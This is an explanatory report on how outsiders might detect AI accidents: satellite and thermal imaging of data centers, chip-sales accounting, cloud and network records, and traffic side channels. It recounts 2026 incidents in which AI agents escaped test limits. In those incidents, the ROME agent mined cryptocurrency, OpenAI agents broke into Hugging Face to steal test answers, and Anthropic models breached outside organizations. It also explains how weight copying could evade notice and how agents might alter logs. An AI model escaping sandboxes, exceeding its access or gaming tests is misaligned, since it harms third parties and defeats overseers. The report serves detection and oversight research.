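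A data center on the seabed would be hard to spot with ordinary satellite cameras, which depend on sunlight that fades quickly in seawater, or with radar, which gets almost no echo from submerged objects. Thermal satellites could look for its heat instead. They have tracked warm water from a Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometers, but that plant has a capacity of about 5,900 MW and releases its warm water at the surface, while heat from a seabed data center would mix with the water above it. Teague and his co-authors calculate that a 150 MW site in a calm lake would warm the surface by about 0.7°C, or by 2.4°C in summer, when the warm upper layer does not mix with the cold water below. In most open coastal waters, they expect the warming to be smaller than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C, so it would not stand out.

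Underwater microphones might work slightly better. The site's transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and a microphone within roughly 5 to 20 kilometers might pick that up. Ships' generators, wind farms and pumping stations produce sound at the same frequencies, so outsiders could infer very little about the source from the hum alone.

Teague and colleagues think that satellites would be much more likely to reveal such a site during construction or maintenance than during normal operation. About 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables that a site of this size would need. Analysts can track these ships by satellite radar and by the radio transponders that commercial vessels carry. Ships would probably also have to return for repairs, because large training runs need frequent manual work. Teague and colleagues also consider this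 kind of site less likely than a hidden one on land.

For sites on land, too, satellite images are better at tracking construction than later activity, according to the Federation of American Scientists. This seriously limits their use for detecting AI accidents, which happen when the computers are running.

### Finding a project and finding an accident

Satellite images are much better suited to showing that an AI project exists than to showing that it has had an accident. A building stays in place for years, so an observer can wait for a clear day, buy another image or look up the permits. But an accident may be over in hours and may change nothing outdoors.

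Even an accident with visible effects would be easy to miss. Suppose a developer loses control of a model and shuts down its data center for six hours, stopping the fans. A satellite that photographs the site once a week would have a less than 4 percent chance (6 ÷ 168) of taking an image during the shutdown. With one image a day, the chance would be 25 percent. Clouds would lower both figures. Each recent high-resolution image can cost hundreds to several thousand dollars, so few public groups could afford daily images of many sites.

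Even if a satellite photographed the site at the right moment, an analyst would still have to work out why the fans had stopped. Engineers might be servicing the cooling system, the weather might be cool, or a training run might have ended.

A fire would be easier to see, and it would at least prove that something had gone wrong. But batteries, transformers and diesel generators can catch fire at any data center, whatever its computers are doing, so a fire would probably be almost no evidence of an AI accident. Even if an AI model had caused the fire by gaining control of the cooling system, an image would show the damage but not the commands that led to it.

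Emergency vehicles might be responding to a fire, a gas leak or an injured worker. New fencing could follow a theft or a protest, or be part of the next stage of construction. At xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, the Federation's analyst saw signs that building work might be continuing after the site had opened, so unfamiliar vehicles and equipment would not necessarily mean anything unusual had happened.

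Satellite images show that work on the second phase of the Fairwater site paused in January 2025, but they don't show why. Epoch AI concluded that the phase would probably take longer than planned, and an image can't establish much more than that.

Most AI accidents probably wouldn't produce any of these signs, because they would happen entirely in software. Epoch AI's cooling model wouldn't help either, since it estimates how much power a site could use rather than how much it is using. Even if it measured actual use, the little extra power that misbehaving agents might draw would be far below its margin of error.

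Outsiders may not know whose project was affected. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from cloud companies, and the arrangement for a particular data center is often secret. Epoch AI lists Google as the owner of the chips in Omaha and Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, as the user, but it marks the user as speculative.

### Using a known location

Once investigators know where a data center is, they can direct other forms of intelligence at it. They can find out which utility supplies the site, which fire department would respond there and which contractors work in the building. An intelligence agency can look for sources among the staff or focus its signals interception on the area. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) likewise says that satellite and infrared images would probably be especially helpful when combined with inspections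 of suspect sites.

Images of a known site have already exposed one apparent violation. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35 there by April 2025. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. Outsiders could check compliance from a good photograph because the turbines stood outdoors and the law limited their number, whereas a fault in an AI model gives them nothing similar to count.

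Knowing a data center's location also helps outsiders check a report of an accident that comes from another source, as it did after the Sverdlovsk leak. If an employee claims that an AI company shut down an entire data center on a particular day, someone who knows the address can search commercial archives for an image from that day, since older images are easier to obtain than new ones. If the image shows the cooling fans turning, the claim would be less credible. If the fans had stopped, the image would support the employee's account, but investigators would still need evidence from inside the company to establish the cause of the shutdown.

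## Would chip sales, cloud accounts or network traffic show an accident?

AI developers buy or rent chips and send data over other companies' networks, so their suppliers hold records that the developers cannot easily alter. Chip sales can help show that a large AI project exists, but an accident would hardly affect them. Cloud companies and network carriers could record some accidents as they happen, but would often mistake them for something else.

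### Chip sales

Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to work out who owns the world's most advanced AI chips. Of 20.2 million chips, 15.7 million could be traced to a particular company. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese customers, whom Epoch AI counts as a group, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further research could identify many of these owners, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden data center.

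The figures given as "chips" appear to be H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns around 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25 percent of the world's total, which implies about 20 million worldwide. The number of physical chips must be smaller, because a newer chip can do the work of several H100s. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so a million missing H100-equivalents could be as few as 435,000 chips of that type.

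Epoch AI divides the chipmakers' revenue among the buyers, without anyone having tracked these chips from the factory to a building. For Nvidia, whose chips provide most of the world's AI computing power, it relies on the company's statements that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. It then divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and the customers' capital spending.

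Any mistake in this process can end up in the remainder. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), this had inflated the category by around 1 million H100-equivalents, as much as Koopmanschap and Barten think might be unaccounted for.

Most of the remainder probably has ordinary owners. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects outside the United States, businesses that run their own models, and research organizations such as the American national laboratories. But Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. Indictments and investigative reporting provide evidence for nearly 300,000 of them.

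Such gaps can take a long time to find. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI published this comparison in September 2026, more than eight months after the end of 2025.

Even so, checking sales records may be a better way to find a secret project than searching for its building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips because so few companies make them and because several small data centers might train a model together. According to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, nuclear inspectors used to concentrate on the sites that governments had declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Chip accounting could have the same weakness.

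A chip's owner is often not its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* separately estimates what the largest developers use. Neither the owner's name nor the size of the purchase would show whether anything had gone wrong.

A software fault normally doesn't destroy chips, so the developer has nothing to replace. Even if all training stopped, the developer could use its chips to serve customers, and those already on order would keep arriving. Sales figures also cover whole quarters. Chipmakers usually record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server manufacturer, and the chips may not be in use until weeks or months later.

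A fall in one company's orders would also be hard to notice in a fast-growing market. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, reaching 2 million H100-equivalents. In the third quarter, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI paused some of its training. These shipments are only an indirect test, since OpenAI gets most of its computing power from other chips. But even if orders did fall after an accident, the fall could have many other causes. Customers canceled or delayed some orders for Nvidia's GB200 systems because of overheating, and official sales to China stopped after the United States tightened its export rules.

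Chip records would be no better at revealing stolen weights. If a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold a copy. Epoch AI's estimates are far too rough to show that someone has 13 extra chips.

### What a cloud company can see

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. All except Meta rent some of it to other companies. OpenAI mostly uses Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company, while Anthropic mostly uses Amazon and Google. A handful of cloud companies could therefore observe much of the computing these developers do. Google's laboratory, DeepMind, presumably runs mostly on Google's chips, so it has no outside host that could notice an accident.

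To run its service and charge for it, a cloud company needs to know quite a lot about each customer:

- who opened the account and how they pay
- how many chips they use, of what type and for how long
- how much data leaves their machines, when, and to which internet addresses

A cloud company can probably measure how much power its chips draw, but this doesn't reveal what a customer's software is doing. The customer can encrypt its data, and the company would quickly lose business if it inspected customers' work without permission.

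*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers whether inspectors could identify a type of work from outside measurements such as power use. It concludes that this would probably be difficult if a government were trying to deceive them. It might be feasible if the inspectors had temporary access to the code, because they could then record the measurements that each type of work produces. A developer that has had an accident may not be trying to deceive anyone, but the host would have the harder task of distinguishing a faulty training run from a sound one, when both may use the chips in exactly the same way.

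If a developer halted a large training run after an accident, the cloud company would see thousands of chips go idle at once. Unlike the electricity utility, it could check whether its own hardware had failed. If the hardware was fine, it would have to ask the customer why the run had stopped. The customer might explain if it wanted help, but the cloud company would probably keep the matter confidential.

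Some proposals include know-your-customer rules, which would require cloud companies to verify who their customers are, as banks must. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses computing power without these rules or something similar. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that only two included them. Verifying customers would make it easier to work out who was responsible for an accident, but it would not reveal that an accident had happened.

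### An agent that rents its own computers

An agent that escaped a developer's control might rent computers with a stolen credit card, or use a stolen password to get into somebody's account. The cloud company might then see an account suddenly request many chips, run them day and night, and connect to unfamiliar addresses.

Human criminals do the same things, for example to mine cryptocurrency at someone else's expense, so the cloud company would probably treat the agent's account as ordinary fraud and close it. That could end the agent's access within hours without anyone learning that an AI was responsible.

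A more distinctive pattern would help, but perhaps not enough. Suppose a cloud company closes 10,000 fraudulent accounts a year, and an AI agent used one of them, typing commands faster than any human could. Criminals also use automated scripts, so suppose 1 percent of the other accounts show the same pattern. The agent's account is then 100 times as likely to show the pattern as another fraudulent account. But about 101 accounts would show it, so each would have only about a 1 percent chance of being the agent's. These numbers are invented, but any company that deals with a lot of fraud would face the same problem.

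Links to a developer would be much stronger evidence. The agent might have opened the account from the developer's network, or with a password the developer had given it for another task. Even then, the cloud company would need a reason to examine that account more closely than others. The rightful owner might provide one by complaining about an unexpected bill, although this could take until the end of the month.

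### The ROME agent

At least once, a cloud company's security system has raised an alarm about an AI agent. A research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was training ROME, a 30-billion-parameter model that carries out programming tasks. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and is rewarded when it succeeds.

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the research team's training servers early one morning. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach other parts of the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers had seen no sign of a problem in their training curves, which show how well a model is learning. They initially assumed that someone had misconfigured the network or that an intruder had broken in.

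The violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The researchers then compared the times of the firewall's alerts with their training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that ROME itself had started the actions responsible. Its instructions did not include these actions, and it did not need them to complete its tasks.

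The firewall detected forbidden traffic, but the traffic also fit a human intruder. Only the developer's logs showed that an AI agent had caused it, so the alerts alone would have been poor evidence of an AI accident. The firewall's operator, Alibaba Cloud, also wasn't much of an outsider, since it and the research team have ties to the same company.

Some evidence did reach the outside world. In one episode, the agent opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside internet address. The operator of the computer at that address and the network carriers in between could have recorded the connection. They would have seen that it came from Alibaba Cloud, which has many customers, but not that an AI agent had opened it. The agent also used some of the training chips to mine cryptocurrency, which probably wouldn't have been obvious from the site's power draw.

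The public learned about the incident because the researchers chose to write about it. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* reports that they first published the paper in December 2025 and revised it in January. The paper does not date the alerts, so we don't know how long after the incident outsiders could first learn of it. The account took up a few paragraphs of a long technical paper, so people could miss it even after publication. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) appeared on 7 March, more than two months after the paper.

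### What encrypted traffic reveals

Most of the traffic in a training run is the chips' exchange of results after each round, which normally stays inside the building. The links between the chips carry far more data than a typical connection to the outside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes using this difference to enforce a treaty by letting 128 chips communicate quickly with one another while limiting their outside connection. The limit would leave enough capacity to send answers to users, but too little to take part efficiently in a larger training run. A developer that trains one model across several sites has to send some of this traffic outside, but an eavesdropper would still find it encrypted.

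Encryption hides the content of a message, but usually not its size or the time it was sent. Chatbots are particularly revealing because many of them send an answer in small pieces as they generate it. A piece is often a single token, which is a word or part of a word. With the usual forms of encryption, each encrypted piece is longer than the original by a fixed amount:

- Encrypted size = original size + constant

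An eavesdropper can therefore record a sequence of sizes and times without reading the text. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), two Microsoft researchers, tested whether such a sequence reveals the subject of a conversation. They chose one subject, whether money laundering is legal, and used a language model to help write 100 versions of the question. They asked 28 AI models each version 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded the encrypted answers and trained three types of classifier to recognize the money-laundering questions, using 20 of the 100 versions only for testing.

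Each classifier's score combined precision (the share of flagged conversations that really are about the subject) and recall (the share of conversations about the subject that it flags). For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97 percent. For one of Amazon's models, the best classifier scored 71.2 percent, the lowest of the 28.

Few of the conversations a real eavesdropper intercepted would be about money laundering, so McDonald and Bar Or projected how well the classifiers would do if there were 10,000 other conversations for each one on the subject. For 17 models, they projected that the best classifier could find a fifth of the conversations about money laundering with no false alarms.

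That projection rests on a small sample. The lower scores in their results imply that each test included only about 2,300 unrelated questions. A single false alarm among those, a rate of more than four per 10,000, would have cut the projected precision at that level of recall from 100 percent to less than 5 percent. McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that they are extrapolating and that real traffic may be harder to classify. They add that an eavesdropper with more data, or with several conversations from the same person, might do better.

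Companies can make this kind of eavesdropping harder. After McDonald and Bar Or reported their findings, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding random amounts of extra text to each piece of an answer. In a test on one model, the extra text lowered the classifier's score from 97.5 to 92.9 percent. Sending several tokens at once or adding fake messages also helped, but no method eliminated the risk.

Whisper Leak shows that a classifier trained on thousands of examples of a specific thing can recognize it in encrypted traffic. Nobody has thousands of recordings of AI accidents, and the next accident might not resemble earlier ones. The eavesdropper in the study also watched the connection between a user and a chatbot, and a contained accident may produce no traffic there. A similar classifier might be more useful after an AI escapes, for example to detect a hacked computer exchanging messages with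 an AI model, but McDonald and Bar Or did not test this.

### Copying a model's weights

The volume of traffic could matter more if someone, or an agent, copied a model's weights to a computer outside the project. For a model with a trillion weights at one byte each, the calculation is:

- 1 trillion × 1 byte = 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits
- 8 trillion bits ÷ 1 gigabit per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours
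- 8 trillion bits ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day = about 93 megabits per second

Smaller models are quicker to copy. A model the size of ROME would take only about four minutes at 1 gigabit per second.

Whether the transfer would stand out depends on how much data the site normally sends. Figures for individual AI data centers are hard to find, so the table uses two imaginary sites: a busy one that serves a popular chatbot and sends 100 gigabits per second, and a quiet one that is used only for training and sends 100 megabits per second.

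| Time taken to copy 1 terabyte | Average rate | Increase at the busy site | Increase at the quiet site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 hours | 1 gigabit per second | 1 percent | 1,000 percent |
| 1 day | 93 megabits per second | 0.09 percent | 93 percent |
| 30 days | 3.1 megabits per second | 0.003 percent | 3 percent |

At the busy site, ordinary changes in demand could easily hide even the fastest of these transfers. At the quiet site, a copy made within a day would stand out to anyone watching total traffic, but a thief could make it harder to notice by spreading it over a month.

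Even a conspicuous transfer might be legitimate. Developers move training data and make backups, and the big cloud companies offer their customers models from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which presumably requires sending the weights to the data centers that run them. The destination would therefore be better evidence than the volume. A terabyte sent to a newly rented server in another country would be more suspicious than a terabyte sent to a known partner, which is routine.

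The developer has the best chance of noticing, because it can check its records to see which files a machine has read and whether anyone approved the transfer. But it has to keep and examine those records, and an agent with enough access might be able to change them.

A cloud host can see how much data a customer sends and where it goes. It may charge for the transfer, but a terabyte would add little to a large developer's bill. The host usually wouldn't know that the data was a model's weights, or that the customer hadn't meant to send it.

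A network carrier would know even less. It could record the sending and receiving addresses and the amount of data, but it also carries huge amounts of other customers' traffic and has little reason to investigate an encrypted transfer that causes no technical problem. If the thief sent the data through several rented servers, the carrier might not see the real destination.

An intelligence agency might have access to several carriers' networks, and it might already be watching the server that received the weights. It could also store traffic records and search them after another source reported a theft, as American analysts went back to old satellite images after the first reports from Sverdlovsk. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how well signals intelligence would work against a hidden AI project, because the operator could suppress the signals it relies on.

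An agency that did detect the transfer might not announce it, since that could reveal which networks it can monitor. It could still privately warn the developer or an international inspector. This has a precedent in nuclear verification, where, as Baker describes, national intelligence agencies voluntarily give tips to inspectors looking for undeclared sites.

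## When AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026, who noticed first?

In the accidents of 2026, victims seldom learned from their own computers' logs that AI agents had broken in. Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion itself but could not tell whose agents were responsible. In most of the other disclosed cases, the AI company apparently found the intrusion in its own files and told the victim weeks or months later.

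### What Hugging Face saw

OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. They got past the limits on the test, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's internal systems, where they expected to find the answers.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company noticed the intrusion from several signals that fitted together in its security records, which a language model sorts to separate likely threats from routine noise. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the company's later and longer account, several security tools had picked up signs while the attack was under way. The alarm came late because the system did not rank those signs as urgent and nobody connected them.

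The agents did most of their work over a weekend. Hugging Face's staff cut off the agents' network access on Monday, 13 July, and the last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC that day. On Thursday the company announced that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so the alarm probably came on the Monday. By then, the agents had probably had broad access for more than a day. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they went from running code on one machine to controlling parts of several computer clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

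Hugging Face then used AI agents to reconstruct what the intruder had done from more than 17,000 logged events, too many to read by hand. This took hours instead of days. Safety filters on the commercial models it tried first had blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers.

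Some of the best evidence came from a machine on another company's cloud service, which the agents had taken over and used as a base. Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' own logs from it and matched them with Hugging Face's records, according to the passages of the company's timeline quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's logs would have been much less useful alone, because the agents had encoded the data they sent. A simple search of those logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen passwords and keys, according to noze.

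On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish, and that the model was "still not known". The company suggested two possibilities: a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safety rules, or a freely available model without any. Both implied a human attacker, and the company reported the matter to the police. Its announcement did not mention the possibility of an accident at an AI company.

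### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI read the announcement and contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI's report dates this to 17 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives 16 July, based on a talk by two OpenAI employees.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on the company's research systems. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test but saw no connection with Hugging Face. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the same account and the network name of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role on 21 July, as Axios'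 *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported.

Each company had part of the evidence, much as the wind record and the list of victims were each part of the evidence from Sverdlovsk. Hugging Face may have had the name of OpenAI's server before it knew what the name meant, but it is unclear when its investigators found the name or whether an outsider would have recognized it.

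Luck also helped. OpenAI's alert on 19 July was set off by other agents that had been gaining access to OpenAI's own systems, not by the attack on Hugging Face. Without that activity, OpenAI might have taken longer to look for stolen credentials, and Hugging Face's case might have stayed on file as a crime by unknown attackers.

OpenAI had also received earlier warnings. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning its research network. Staff linked the scanning to an ExploitGym test but decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded a server, investigators found that the agents had gained administrator access to it. The company made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several such signs or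 failed to act on them. Outsiders could not have seen the alerts because they concerned OpenAI's internal network.

Two nonprofits that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, later examined the agents' behavior at OpenAI's request. But OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings before the tests resumed and the alert of 19 July, so the public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of those events.

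### When did the intrusion begin?

Published accounts give different dates for the start of the intrusion, partly because they count different events:

- 8 July: agents reach the internet and begin looking for material from Hugging Face, according to OpenAI.
- 9 July, 02:28 UTC: the earliest action that Hugging Face recovered, according to the timeline quoted by skybrian.
- 9 July: the day the agents entered Hugging Face's servers, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*.
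- 11 July: the first day on which agents compromised Hugging Face's internal systems, according to OpenAI.
- The week of 13 July: the date of the breach in an early report by The Stack.

The date of 11 July fits the other evidence best. According to Hugging Face's timeline, the agents were inside its systems for about two and a half days. Their last action was on Monday afternoon, so they would have entered early on Saturday, 11 July. The company's first announcement also described a weekend intrusion. Forlini's date is probably that of the first recovered action, which came before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The Stack seems to have mistaken the week of detection for the week of the attack.

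The intrusion also had no clear starting point. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed on the internet, and checked that they worked. Hugging Face could have mistaken this for customers logging in. Agents had also used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, during unrelated training, and it is unclear whether anyone at Hugging Face noticed. OpenAI has no evidence that the May activity contributed to the July attack.

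If the 11 July date is correct, Hugging Face detected the intrusion within about 60 hours, roughly as long as it took after the Chernobyl accident for an alarm to go off at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant. But Swedish analysts had a list of possible sources the same day, while Hugging Face needed another week and OpenAI's help to learn whose agents had broken in.

### The other accidents

*Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent also hacked an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and that OpenAI has apologized. The agent reached the portal on 18 June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The Australian government did not learn of the Medicare hack until 10 September, 84 days after it happened. It is unclear whether the portal's operators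 noticed anything unusual before then.

Anthropic found its accidents by searching its own records. After an evaluation, it scanned 141,000 transcripts of what models wrote and did during tasks, and found three cases in which a model had broken into an outside organization. Anthropic disclosed the cases on 30 July, and Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* dated the tests back to April. The earliest victim may therefore not have heard about the breach for almost four months.

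The scan missed a fourth case. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic had left much of the search to an AI agent, which overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic's staff found them in August while preparing transcripts for METR, though the accident had happened in January. The model, Claude Opus 4.6, had accidentally made its practice target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it. It then got into a third party's machine, gained administrator access and changed settings. It stopped when it reached its limit on how much text it could process. Nobody at Anthropic had intervened, and apparently nobody at the target had either.

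Anthropic has told the affected organizations about all four cases. It is unclear whether any of them had already noticed an intruder. They may have noticed one and assumed it was an ordinary criminal.

On 15 October, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, announced that AI models under test had broken into the live systems of Indian organizations and read confidential records. None of the organizations had detected the break-ins, and in every case the AI company had reported it. CERT-In did not name the companies or the victims, so some of these cases may be ones that OpenAI or Anthropic had already disclosed. Adding them to the others might count the same accident twice.

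Models from Meta and Google were also involved in incidents during tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking abilities. The dates and the targets' role are unclear. An outside tester creates another chance of detection because it has its own logs of what the model did. But it works under contract and may have to keep its findings confidential, so the target and the public may not learn what it found.

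| Event | Date | Who noticed first | Who attributed it | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face, by comparing evidence | Up to 2.5 days for the intrusion; 9 days to identify OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent at the Medicare portal | 18 June | Apparently OpenAI; the operators' role is unclear | Apparently OpenAI | 84 days |
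| Three intrusions by Anthropic models | April or later | Anthropic, as far as is known | Anthropic | Up to about 4 months |
| Intrusion by Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic, in August | Anthropic | At least 6 months |
| Intrusions into Indian organizations | Not published | The AI companies | The AI companies | Unknown |
| Meta and Google models tested by Irregular | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

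The lag in the table ends when someone outside the developer learned of the event. The figures for Anthropic's cases are rough because the dates when it told each victim are not public.

A larger collection of cases also shows long delays. By 30 October, Manifold Security, an AI agent security company, had listed 59 public incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. The median time from the first action to public disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). The true median is probably longer, because the list includes incidents up to September 2026, and one from that month could be included only if it was disclosed within two months.

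### The missing cases

In the cases where it is clear who noticed first, Hugging Face was the only target that noticed before anyone else did. The table can only include accidents that somebody found, attributed and disclosed, so we can't conclude from it that targets usually miss stray agents.

Published cases could make targets look either more or less alert than they are. Suppose that stray AI agents broke into 30 organizations in a year. Three of the targets noticed, and investigators later traced the agents to a developer. Developers found nine more cases in their own records, all of which the targets had missed. Nobody connected the other 18 with an AI accident. The public record would then include 12 intrusions, of which targets noticed 3, or 25 percent. If the targets missed all 18 of the others, the true figure is 10 percent. But if six of those 18 targets noticed an intruder and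 blamed criminals, the true figure is 9 out of 30, or 30 percent.

The cases are also not independent of one another. OpenAI told ITPro that the Hugging Face incident had prompted a wider review of its agents' actions, starting with the most serious effects on third parties. Anthropic disclosed its first three cases nine days after OpenAI's admission. Without the alarm at Hugging Face, some of the later cases might never have been found. A developer that keeps poor records, or chooses not to search them, would have no cases to report, so its absence from the table is little evidence of safety.

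Hugging Face is also an unusual target because it is an AI company with a security team and a language model that reads its logs. A small business or local government office would probably have less chance of noticing a break-in, especially if the agent only read a few files and left. Outsiders did find some milder activity by OpenAI's agents, including notes on a German wiki, but it was on pages that anyone could read.

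### Telling an AI from a human

A stray agent's break-in looks like a criminal's because both exploit the same weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems. Hugging Face concluded that a capable human could have found and used the same flaws. The target's records seldom show whether an AI was responsible, as was the case with the firewall alerts about ROME.

Even so, Hugging Face recognized within days that the intruder was an AI agent. The company had seen many thousands of actions from a large number of short-lived machines. Most of the intruder's attempts failed, but it kept trying different approaches, switching when something blocked it and returning to earlier ones.

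The combination of speed and adaptation in the intruders' actions pointed to an AI. Hugging Face's investigators recovered 7,677 actions from 11 July, the busiest day, or about one every 11 seconds. An ordinary scanning program is much faster, but it repeats a fixed list of requests, while these actions changed in response to what the agents found. A person can adapt in that way too, but could hardly do so every 11 seconds for a whole day, and a large team of people would be expensive.

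Hugging Face could not see how many agents were involved. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* reported that the company had noticed tens of thousands of AIs, but it had counted actions. Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, gives a better figure from inside OpenAI: about 1,200 agents used a shared message board between 7 and 13 July. One agent that opened a thousand connections might have looked much the same from outside as a thousand agents.

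### Telling an accident from a crime

A case from the autumn shows how little these features reveal about the cause. Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, disclosed on 2 December that an autonomous agent had tried to get into its systems for about two weeks. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that the agent used more than 40 disposable accounts and roughly 290 proxies, which are machines that hide where traffic comes from. At its busiest, the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, or more than 60 a second.

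This attack was deliberate, as someone had told the agent to obtain credentials for advanced AI models on Amazon's cloud. Perplexity's investigators could read the agent's instructions because the attacker had left a server exposed, with over 10,000 files on it. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026), the operator used a freely available framework called Cairn, which breaks a goal into tasks and assigns them to several agents. In one campaign, a single agent created 276 further tasks by itself over 19.5 hours, with up to 14 running at once. It marked 37 lines of attack as dead ends and later returned to 19 of them for new ideas.

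Perplexity's own agent platform flagged the activity on 2 November. The attacker had created the first accounts between 24 and 28 October and kept the volume low until that day. The agent's speed exposed it, and a slower one might have gone unnoticed for longer. The agent got into two other companies. Perplexity warned both on 4 November, while the intrusions were still under way, according to NDTV Profit's *'13 Minutes, 48,000 Requests'* (2026). It is unclear whether either company had already noticed.

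The accident at Hugging Face and the deliberate attack on Perplexity both involved speed, parallel work and disposable machines. These signs make it more likely that an AI was involved, but if criminals' agents show them as often as stray ones, they don't help distinguish an accident from an AI-assisted crime. An investigator would then have to rely on how common each is. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* cites a criminal campaign in September in which AI agents broke into the systems of 395 organizations in 48 countries. Nobody has disclosed accidents on anything like that scale. A company that discovers an AI in its network would therefore be right to suspect a criminal first, although that suspicion would be mistaken in a case like Hugging Face's.

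The data an intruder takes can reveal more about who or what it is than its speed does. The only customer content that OpenAI's agents accessed at Hugging Face was in five datasets with solutions to ExploitGym and a similar test. A criminal would more likely have looked for customers' secrets or something to sell. The answers to a hacking test are mainly useful to someone taking it, which points to an AI under evaluation. Still, a person might want them too, for example to make a model's test results look better than they are. The choice of data also would not have identified OpenAI, since other developers could run the same tests.

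The features of the attack could not identify the developer either, because many people can use the same model and different models can run in the same framework. At Hugging Face, the traffic came from a machine belonging to an uninvolved company. OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the attack through two matching credentials, a server name and a shared storage account. An agent that left none of these would have been much harder to trace, even if it had done the same things to its target.

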